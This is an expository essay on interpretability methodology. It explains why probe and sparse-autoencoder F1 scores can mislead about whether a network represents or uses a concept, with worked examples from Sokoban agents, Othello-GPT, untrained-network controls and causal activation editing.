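The lower-bound argument is that a design which fails on synthetic data has little chance on a real model. This also requires the synthetic problem to be no harder than the real one. SynthSAEBench's designers estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in 2,000 dimensions. In the data that Korznikov and colleagues used, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest neighbour would be roughly 0.36, more than twice as high as in SynthSAEBench. Failure on the Korznikov data is therefore weaker evidence about language models,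 which have thousands of dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that their benchmark reproduces several findings from language models, including the strength of Matryoshka SAEs, the weakness of matching pursuit and the advantage of probes. This supports the benchmark's relevance, although these patterns were already known when they built it. Doing well on the benchmark is weaker evidence about a method than doing badly. Chanin suspects that Claude's improvements are partly specific to this one synthetic model, and in early tests on language models, the new encoder did not seem to work at the setting that had scored best.

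## Why a high score does not show that the network uses the concept

A trained network does something with its activations, and a high F1 often serves as evidence about what that is. The argument runs in four steps:

1. The unit fires when the concept is present and stays off when it is absent.
2. So the unit carries information about the concept.
3. So the network has learned to represent the concept.
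4. So the network acts on it.

F1 measures only how well the unit and the concept match in the scored cases. Concluding that the network uses the concept requires further assumptions, which may be wrong. The unit may track a different concept that happens to coincide with the labelled one. The information may come straight from the input, without any learning. The network may also contain information that has no effect on its output. Researchers at FAR.AI tested this last possibility in Sokoban by editing the agent's activations and watching its moves. Two of their probes had an F1 above 70%, but edits based on them had almost no effect on the agent.

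### Concepts that coincide in the test levels

Every level that Taufeeque and colleagues used for scoring has four boxes and four targets, so the number of empty targets always equals the number of boxes off target. A unit that fires when exactly two boxes are off target would therefore have an F1 of 1 for "exactly two targets are empty", and scoring it on more levels of this kind would not change that.

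With a fifth box, the two concepts are never true together, because three boxes are off target whenever two targets are empty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test positions come from five-box levels, and each concept is true in a fifth of those positions and a fifth of the rest.

| Test positions | TP | FP | FN | F1 for "two targets are empty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 with four boxes | 190 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
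| 50 with five boxes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
| All 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |

The unit is wrong in all 20 positions where the concepts differ, even though its overall F1 of 0.95 makes it look like a good detector with a few random errors. Held-out levels don't reveal this if they come from the same generator as the rest. The researcher has to think of the rival concept, build levels where the two concepts differ, and score those levels separately.

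In one real case, the chess features seemed to detect check but depended on the plus sign in the notation. There are many more such cases in language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common each word is.

### High scores from untrained networks

A unit can track exactly the right concept and still be little evidence of what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

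Heap and colleagues had no exact labels, so they had a language model describe when each feature fires and then use the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and computed the area under the ROC curve for these judgments. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

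One possible explanation is that random layers preserve the structure an SAE looks for. If an input is a sum of a few directions $d_i$ with strengths $c_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i c_i d_i = \sum_i c_i\,(W d_i).$$

The directions change but the strengths stay the same, so an SAE can still find a feature for each direction. Random layers may also make activations sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in toy models and left open which matters more.

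In the random networks, most features fired on one particular word or very few, such as "trainers" or "papers", while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The description scores did not reflect this difference because single-word features are easy to describe.

The problem was milder in smaller models, where trained networks scored noticeably higher than random ones. It also seems milder in board games, since SAEs on random chess and Othello networks scored much lower on coverage and reconstruction than SAEs on trained ones. But some game concepts are visible in the input. Each type of tile in the Sokoban agent's input has its own colour, so an accurate target detector is weak evidence of learning unless its score is compared with one from an untrained agent.

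Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict an agent's future moves. Probes given only the raw board did far worse than probes given the agent's activations, so the agent must have computed something about its future. The researchers also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. When the probes decoded a copy's plans more accurately, that copy also tended to gain more from extra computing time. But plans and ability both improve with training, so this correlation doesn't prove that the agent follows the plans.

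### Editing the agent's plan

A direct test is to change the plan and see whether the agent follows the new one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's activations until a probe predicted a different move, then checked whether the agent made that move.

Let $h$ be the activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired answer, so that the probe's output is $h \cdot p$ plus a constant. The smallest edit that raises $h \cdot p$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ is

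$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

The edit moves along $p$ because the output rises fastest in that direction. For example, if $p = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 0)$, the output is 3. To reach $\alpha = 13$, the edit adds $10/25 = 0.4$ times $p$, which gives $h' = (2.2, 1.6)$. If the output is already above $\alpha$, the edit leaves $h$ unchanged. The researchers first tried adding the same multiple of $p$ every time, but this made the agent move at random.

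They applied the edit at every step. They tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and reported the best result, because the edit has no effect if $\alpha$ is too low and makes the agent move at random if it is too high. The table compares each probe's F1 with how often the agent behaved as predicted from the edited activations. All values are percentages.

| Concept | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
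|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.4 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The F1 for agent directions is 14 points below that for box directions, but their average causal effect is only a sixth as large. The probe for the next box has a slightly higher F1 than the probe for agent directions and an even smaller effect. The F1 column alone gives no reason to expect that one of the four concepts controls the agent much more than the others.

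Even for box directions, fewer than half of the edits worked. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the agent didn't follow edits that would obviously make the level unsolvable, such as by having it push a box against a wall where the box could never reach a target. These failures suggest that other information can override the agent's box plan, not that the agent ignores the plan.

The best-case score is meant to allow for this. For each case, the researchers tried all three directions that the agent would not otherwise have chosen, and counted a success if any of them worked. But three attempts raise the score even without unsolvable levels. If each attempt succeeded independently with the average probability $a$, at least one would succeed with probability

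$$1 - (1-a)^3.$$

Three independent attempts would give 82% for box directions, 20% for agent directions, 16% for the next box and 13% for the next target, all close to the reported scores in the best-case column. The evidence that the agent rejects harmful pushes comes from watching individual levels.

### Why a probe can read what the network ignores

In the follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues used their labels for the agent's channels to edit those channels directly. They counted an edit as successful if the agent took any alternative action, so these scores correspond to the best-case column.

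| Concept | Editing the channels | Editing along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3 ± 2.1 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 ± 2.1 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

For box movement, the gap is not much larger than the margins of error. For agent movement, the channels did more than twice as well as the probes, so the network uses this concept far more than the probe results suggested. Taufeeque and colleagues say the gaps arise because the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the agent's moves.

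The smallest edit changes each channel in proportion to its weight $p_i$, so channel $i$ accounts for a share $p_i^2 / \lVert p \rVert^2$ of the rise in the probe's output. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to a channel that controls the agent and 3 to a correlated channel that doesn't. Then 90% of the rise comes from the channel that doesn't control the agent. After the edit, the probe predicts the new move, but the channel that controls the agent has hardly changed.

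The follow-up doesn't report how much weight the probes put on such channels. One candidate is the cell state, a second set of 32 values that each layer keeps alongside its 32 channels. The 2024 probes for future directions read both sets, which look very similar. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, the agent's performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the channels left it unable to solve any level. Weight on the cell state would therefore help a probe's F1 more than it helps an edit, although no one has tested whether this explains the gaps.

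Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied an extreme case in a small transformer that predicts a sequence of symbols generated by a hidden process with three states. The best possible prediction depends on the probability of each state given the symbols so far. A program can compute these probabilities exactly, and also what the network should predict after any change to those probabilities.

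An ordinary least-squares probe read the probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009, but edits along its directions barely changed the network's predictions. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, had 42 times the error. When Emneby and colleagues edited along the second probe's directions, the mean squared error of the network's predictions was about a hundredth of what it was with the first probe.

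The cause lies in how least squares sets the weights. If the probe reads the activations along uncorrelated directions, the weight on direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activation along $v$ and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of samples. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. For example, a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. In the small transformer, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight.

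Testing on held-out sequences did not expose the problem there, because the unpenalised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the penalised one, even though edits along it had no effect. In the language model Llama-2-7B, where Emneby and colleagues probed for people's birth years, the bad probe could be detected on held-out data. Their theory covers least-squares probes, whereas the Sokoban probes for directions are classifiers that already had a penalty. But Taufeeque and colleagues chose the penalty's strength to maximise F1. Choosing it by the effect of edits, as Emneby and colleagues recommend, might have given the agent-direction probe a higher causal score.

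Information can also remain in a network after the network has stopped using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in artificial images. In the final layers, probes could predict the total with more than 90% accuracy from the patches that contained shapes. Yet replacing those patches' activations with activations from an image with a different number of shapes no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network had already passed the count to the separate token that produces its answer.

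### When a low causal effect misleads

The score of 53.2% for the agent channels probably understates how much the agent uses them. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, but their test did not exclude pushes. If edits always worked while the agent was walking freely and never while it was pushing, a score of 53.2% would only mean that the agent was walking freely in 53.2% of the cases.

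In a small demonstration in the 2024 paper, the agent had two equally good routes to the level's only box, which was next to a target. Without edits, it walked three steps along one route, then turned round and took the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent directions on the first step only, it followed whichever route they chose. In a similar level with two equally good routes for the box, editing the agent directions had no effect, but editing the box directions did. They conclude that the agent relies mainly on its box plan and uses the agent directions when the box plan doesn't determine the next move.

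Bush and colleagues tested the same idea on their own agent with two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 handmade levels by rotation and reflection. The levels offered a short and a long route, either for the agent to reach the boxes (the first set) or for it to push a box to a target (the second). They added the probe's "never" direction on squares along the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they used probes with random weights.

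| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Here the agent edits worked better than the box edits in every layer, the opposite order from the FAR.AI results. The agents, concepts and edits all differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the agent's route mattered in these levels, while in ordinary levels the boxes often determine it. A causal score therefore depends on the test levels, as F1 does.

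The random probes also show that causal scores need a baseline. In five of the six comparisons, random edits sent the agent or the box along the long route about 30% of the time, and the rate varied widely between random probes. The FAR.AI scores have no such baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with SAEs. Their test transfers some SAE features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" inside a language model. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on this test, and SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.73. Because the test uses training to choose which features to transfer, a large set of poorly chosen features may be enough to score well. Successful edits show that a set of features can control the model's answer, but not that the SAE has found the concepts the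 model uses.

An edit can also work for the wrong reason, if it pushes activations to values that never occur in normal use and these trigger parts of the network that otherwise play no role. To reduce this risk in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues copied in only activation values recorded for another person's name.

### Removing information instead of changing it

Another approach, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has identified and measures the change in behaviour. Researchers introduced it for language models in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), it showed that how well a probe detects a property need not match how much that property matters for the task. The removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method's control,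 which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Sokoban agent's memory. They divided its 96 channels into 59 path channels, which mark future movements of the boxes or the agent, and 37 others. They then zeroed the values that a group of channels had stored from the previous step and recomputed them from the previous image. This erased what those channels had built up over several steps but left them able to respond to the board.

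| Channels erased | Number | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |

The larger number of path channels is not the main reason for the difference, because erasing a random selection of 37 path channels still reduced the agent's performance about four times as much as erasing 37 other channels. This is good evidence that the agent stores its plans in the path channels and needs them to solve levels. The experiment doesn't test the label of any single channel, because erasing the whole group would cause the same drop if the labels for "left" and "right" were swapped.

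The other 37 channels can affect the agent's behavior despite the small drop. They include the four channels that show the next action on every square, and edits to those four almost always control the agent's move. The agent recomputes these four channels from its plan at every step, so erasing their old values does little harm.

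## Why a low score does not show that the concept is absent

If no unit has a high F1 for a concept, the network may lack the information altogether. Three other situations give the same result. Many units may each hold part of the information, the network may store it under a different description from the researcher's, or the SAE may have failed to extract it. Further tests can tell these apart:

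| Cause of the low score | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network lacks the information | Train a flexible probe on all the activations, and another on an untrained network | Both probes do equally badly |
| Many units share the information | Train a linear probe on all the activations, and score groups of units | The probe or the group does much better than any single unit |
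| The network uses a different description | Relabel the same cases, or score subsets of them separately | The score jumps under the new labels, or is high in one subset and low in another |
| The SAE did not extract the information | Run probes on the SAE's reconstruction, and train other SAEs | The probes do worse than on the original activations, or another SAE has a matching feature |

A network may encode a concept differently from how the researcher describes it. A simple example is a unit that fires one square away from its concept. A less obvious example, in Othello, misled researchers for a time.

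### Black and white, mine and yours

Linear probes did badly on the black, white and empty labels that Li and colleagues used. The probes' error rate was at least 20.4% in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained one. The trained network therefore held the information, apparently in a form that linear probes couldn't decode.

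Nanda and colleagues went back to linear probes with their "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels, which depend on whose turn it is.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Error in the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
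| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The size of the linear probes' error suggests that they could tell whether a tile was occupied but learned little about the disc's colour. Li and colleagues note that always guessing "empty" has an error rate of 47%, so 47% of the tiles hold a disc. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time, close to the measured 20–25%.

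For an occupied tile, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $s$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $m$ and $s$ are equal, so the product $ms$ gives its colour. Suppose a weighted sum $\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$ were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the two black cases would give $2\gamma > 0$, and adding the two white cases would give $2\gamma < 0$, so no such sum exists. A linear probe for black can therefore fail even when the network stores both $m$ and $s$ perfectly.

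The same mismatch lowers the F1 of a single unit. Take a unit that fires exactly when the disc on one tile is "mine", and score it against the label "black" over eight positions:

| Position | To move | Disc | Unit fires | Result for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Black | Yes | Hit |
| 2 | White | Black | No | Miss |
| 3 | Black | Black | Yes | Hit |
| 4 | White | Black | No | Miss |
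| 5 | Black | White | No | True negative |
| 6 | White | White | Yes | False alarm |
| 7 | Black | White | No | True negative |
| 8 | White | White | Yes | False alarm |

Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, although the unit is a perfect detector of "mine". A unit that always fires would get an F1 of 0.67. Scoring each player's turns separately gives an F1 of 1 on black's turns and 0 on white's, whereas a vague or noisy unit would have a mediocre score on both.

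Turns don't always alternate, because a player without a legal move forfeits the turn. The list of moves does not mark forfeits, so Cao and colleagues replay each game to find out who is to move. If the labels were instead based on odd and even move numbers, a single forfeit would swap "mine" and "yours" until the next forfeit, and a perfect detector would have an F1 of 0 over those moves.

### Choosing between two accurate descriptions

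The non-linear probes for colour are almost as accurate as the linear ones for "mine" and "yours", so accuracy alone doesn't show which description the network uses. Editing the network's representation of the board doesn't show this either. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in that representation and counted the network's errors, meaning legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. It made an average of 0.10 errors when they edited along the linear directions and 0.12 when they used Li and colleagues' method with a non-linear probe, compared with 2.72 without an edit.

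Better evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from the network's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves. Some heads copy only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's. The result also holds across networks of different sizes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that, at a given layer, linear probes with the new labels were about equally accurate in models with one to eight layers.

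Even "mine on D3" may not be the most basic description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three states. It scores state $c$ on square $s$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c,$$

where $B$ is a matrix computed from the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. In a full-sized version, Lee and colleagues could recover the separate probes' directions almost exactly from its weights. The 192 tile concepts are therefore one accurate way to divide up this information, but a unit that tracked a whole row, for example, would not necessarily be worse.

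### When the information may really be missing

Othello-GPT needs the board only to predict legal moves, and late in the game it may have easier ways to predict them. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and in some positions it never had the full board right. They could not tell whether the network skips computing an exact board or fails to compute it correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, so most of the information must be present. If they labeled the players strictly by odd and even moves, as their description suggests, forfeited turns would have made some labels wrong, which could also explain part of the drop in accuracy.

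Information can also be missing at one point in a network and present at the next. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty tiles from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention heads and 98.9% immediately after them. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole network lacks the concept.

### An SAE that found few board squares

An experiment posted online in early 2024 tested whether an SAE would find the concepts that probes had found in Othello. The researcher trained a new transformer on 640,000 random games. It predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original model. Even so, linear probes on its sixth layer detected 180 of the 192 tile states with an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four centre squares, which are never empty.

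The SAE had 1,024 features, with about 122 active at a time. Only nine features detected a tile state with an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine were for "empty". The best feature for identifying a disc's owner reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs can't be flipped. Ten training runs from different random starting points repeatedly found features for the corners and for squares near the centre, and missed most of the rest.

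Since the probes read the same activations, missing information can't explain this result. The SAE's design explains part of it. The count rose from nine to 33 when the researcher stopped forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights and tried earlier layers. The weak transformer is a less likely cause, because another group got very similar results with SAEs on the original network. The SAE also left 17% of the variance unexplained. Running the probes on its reconstruction would have shown whether the missing board states were in that 17%, but the researcher did not run this test.

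The choice of layer may also matter. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes features trained on what each part of Othello-GPT adds, instead of on the running total. It reports many features such as "e-2 is own piece" in the second to fifth layers, but mostly features for empty squares and legal moves in the sixth. The examples show that such features exist, but the paper does not report the share of tile states that have a matching feature.

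Some features had a different description, such as one that fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. The sparsity penalty can favour such a feature. Suppose each of the five discs adds a perpendicular direction of length 1 to the activations. Five separate features need a total activation of 5, but one feature pointing along the sum of the directions needs only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. If the pattern is common enough, giving it its own feature lowers the SAE's penalty. That feature has high precision for "white on F4" but misses every white disc on F4 outside the pattern.

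SAE features can together preserve nearly the whole board, as they did in Karvonen and colleagues' larger SAEs, even when many of them don't individually match any one square.

### Who chooses the concepts

One objection in the online discussion was that researchers cannot choose which concepts a network uses. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, so features for legal moves would be natural, but it does not need a separate feature for each square. On this view, the experiment tested the researcher's expectations more than it tested the SAE.

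The researcher agreed that the network might use other concepts, but thought this was the reason to worry. Probes had shown that the network contains a human-understandable description of the board, and the SAE had missed it while still finding interpretable features. The same could happen with a far more capable system, where nobody would have probes to show what the SAE had missed.

The objection is correct that a low score doesn't prove the SAE's features wrong. But the SAE is still an unreliable tool for finding a particular concept, because anyone who looked only at its features would have missed most of the board. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. An SAE can have many such features and still lack one for the concept a researcher needs.

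*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a limit that better training can't remove. If two true features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The book concludes that an SAE does not reveal a unique set of features.

Nanda and colleagues give the choice of "black" and "white" as an example of projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They also found a concept that a list of board states would leave out, "this tile has just flipped", which a linear probe detected with an F1 of up to 97.1%. Subtracting its direction changed the network's moves roughly as if the tile had not flipped. A fixed list can therefore miss concepts that the network uses and include ones it doesn't.

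### Splitting one concept among several features

An SAE may also divide a concept among several features that each cover some of the cases, which is called feature splitting. It differs from absorption, which leaves one general feature with gaps.

Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 cases, and five features each fire on a different 20 of those 100 and on one case without the concept.

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
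|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 20 | 1 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| All five joined by "or" | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If $n$ features with perfect precision share a concept equally, each has a recall of $1/n$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a concept is split among several features, each of which fires on a separate, equal share of the concept's examples and on nothing else. Each feature then has perfect precision but low recall, so its F1 is 0.67 with two features, 0.18 with ten, and 0.04 with fifty. A larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) could therefore have lower single-feature scores even if it kept all the information.

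In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found a severe case in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The order of the names is a binary property, but their SAEs often split it among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of sentences that had the same name order but nothing else recognisable in common.

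The splits were more similar across different random seeds or different training data than chance would produce, so overfitting was not the whole cause. The training objective itself can reward splitting. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, a suitable SAE with many randomly placed features had a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster, even with unlimited data.

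### Supervised feature dictionaries

To avoid assuming one feature per concept, Makelov and colleagues first built a reference set of features from labels, a supervised feature dictionary. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that completes it, the repeated name, and the order of the two. The feature for value $v$ of attribute $A$ is the average activation when the attribute has that value, minus the overall average:

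$$u_{A=v} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid A = v] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

One edit changes "Anna" to "Mary" by subtracting the feature for "Anna" and adding the one for "Mary". The test is whether the model then gives the same next word as it does when activations from a real sentence about Mary are inserted. Except for the repeated name, where the two often agreed even without an edit, the words matched more than 80% of the time. These results show how well edits can work with the chosen attributes.

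The same task is then repeated with an SAE. For each sentence, a search chooses up to $k$ of the SAE's features to remove or add so that the activation comes as close as possible to that of the target sentence. No feature has to match "Anna" by itself, and the search can choose different features for different sentences.

Because of this freedom, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of the three attributes could make any edit by swapping one feature for another, without having separated the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

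In the 2024 experiments, standard SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised features. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. In the version published in 2025, Makelov and colleagues added gated and top-k SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, and these did about as well as the supervised features with only two feature changes. The earlier failure was therefore due at least partly to the type of SAE rather than to information missing from the model. Restricting the search to features with a high F1 for the attribute made the edits somewhat worse, which suggests that some low-scoring features were useful.

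Makelov and colleagues found a clear case of SAEs missing a concept that the network uses. One attention head receives two names, the one that completes the sentence and the one that is repeated, and removing either affects the model's answer by a similar amount. The SAEs learned many features for the completing name but few for the repeated name, whose supervised features were slightly smaller in magnitude. When the researchers artificially shrank the signal for the completing name, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. The researchers call this feature occlusion.

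More recent work also allows several features per concept. In 2026, for example, Klotz and colleagues built groups of features in vision models and tested them on edited images. But people still choose the attributes, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different set might fit the model's computation equally well.

### Too much freedom to redescribe

Relabelling, joining features and searching for better descriptions can raise the score of a good unit that had a bad label, but they can also give a meaningless unit a high score. Makelov and colleagues point out that a list of the cases in which a feature fires always has the highest F1, a score of 1, but explains nothing. A useful description therefore also has to be simple, and simplicity is hard to define. Their own search allowed descriptions such as "the name is one of these ten".

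Suppose a test set has 100 sentences, each with a different name, and a unit fires on ten of them at random. A description that lists those ten names gets an F1 of 1. On 100 new sentences with the same names, the unit again fires on ten at random, and the description's expected F1 falls to 0.1. New data can therefore show that the description is false, but only if nobody adjusts the list to fit the new data.

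With plenty of data, chance matches are a smaller problem than the number of possible descriptions suggests. The 192 Othello tile states can form about 1.16 million combinations of three. If each description were true in 10% of 1,000 cases, the formula for the best of many random scores would give an F1 of about 0.19 for 192 descriptions and 0.25 for 1.16 million. An F1 of 0.95 on new games therefore reflects a real pattern. It is harder to tell whether the description is the simplest one that fits.

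The change from colours to "mine" and "yours" passes this test easily. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the whole board at once, instead of choosing a description separately for each square, and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. The new labels also led to a correct prediction about edits.

*How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides a less convincing example. Du and colleagues looked for SAE features of Othello-GPT that detect "stable" tiles, whose discs can't flip for the rest of the game, and counted those with an AUROC above 0.8. They caution that the matches varied between random seeds and that the features may represent simpler things, such as occupied edges or corners. This is likely for corners, where every disc is stable and the labels for "stable" and "occupied" are therefore identical. Scoring only occupied tiles away from the corners would test more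 fairly whether any feature tracks stability.
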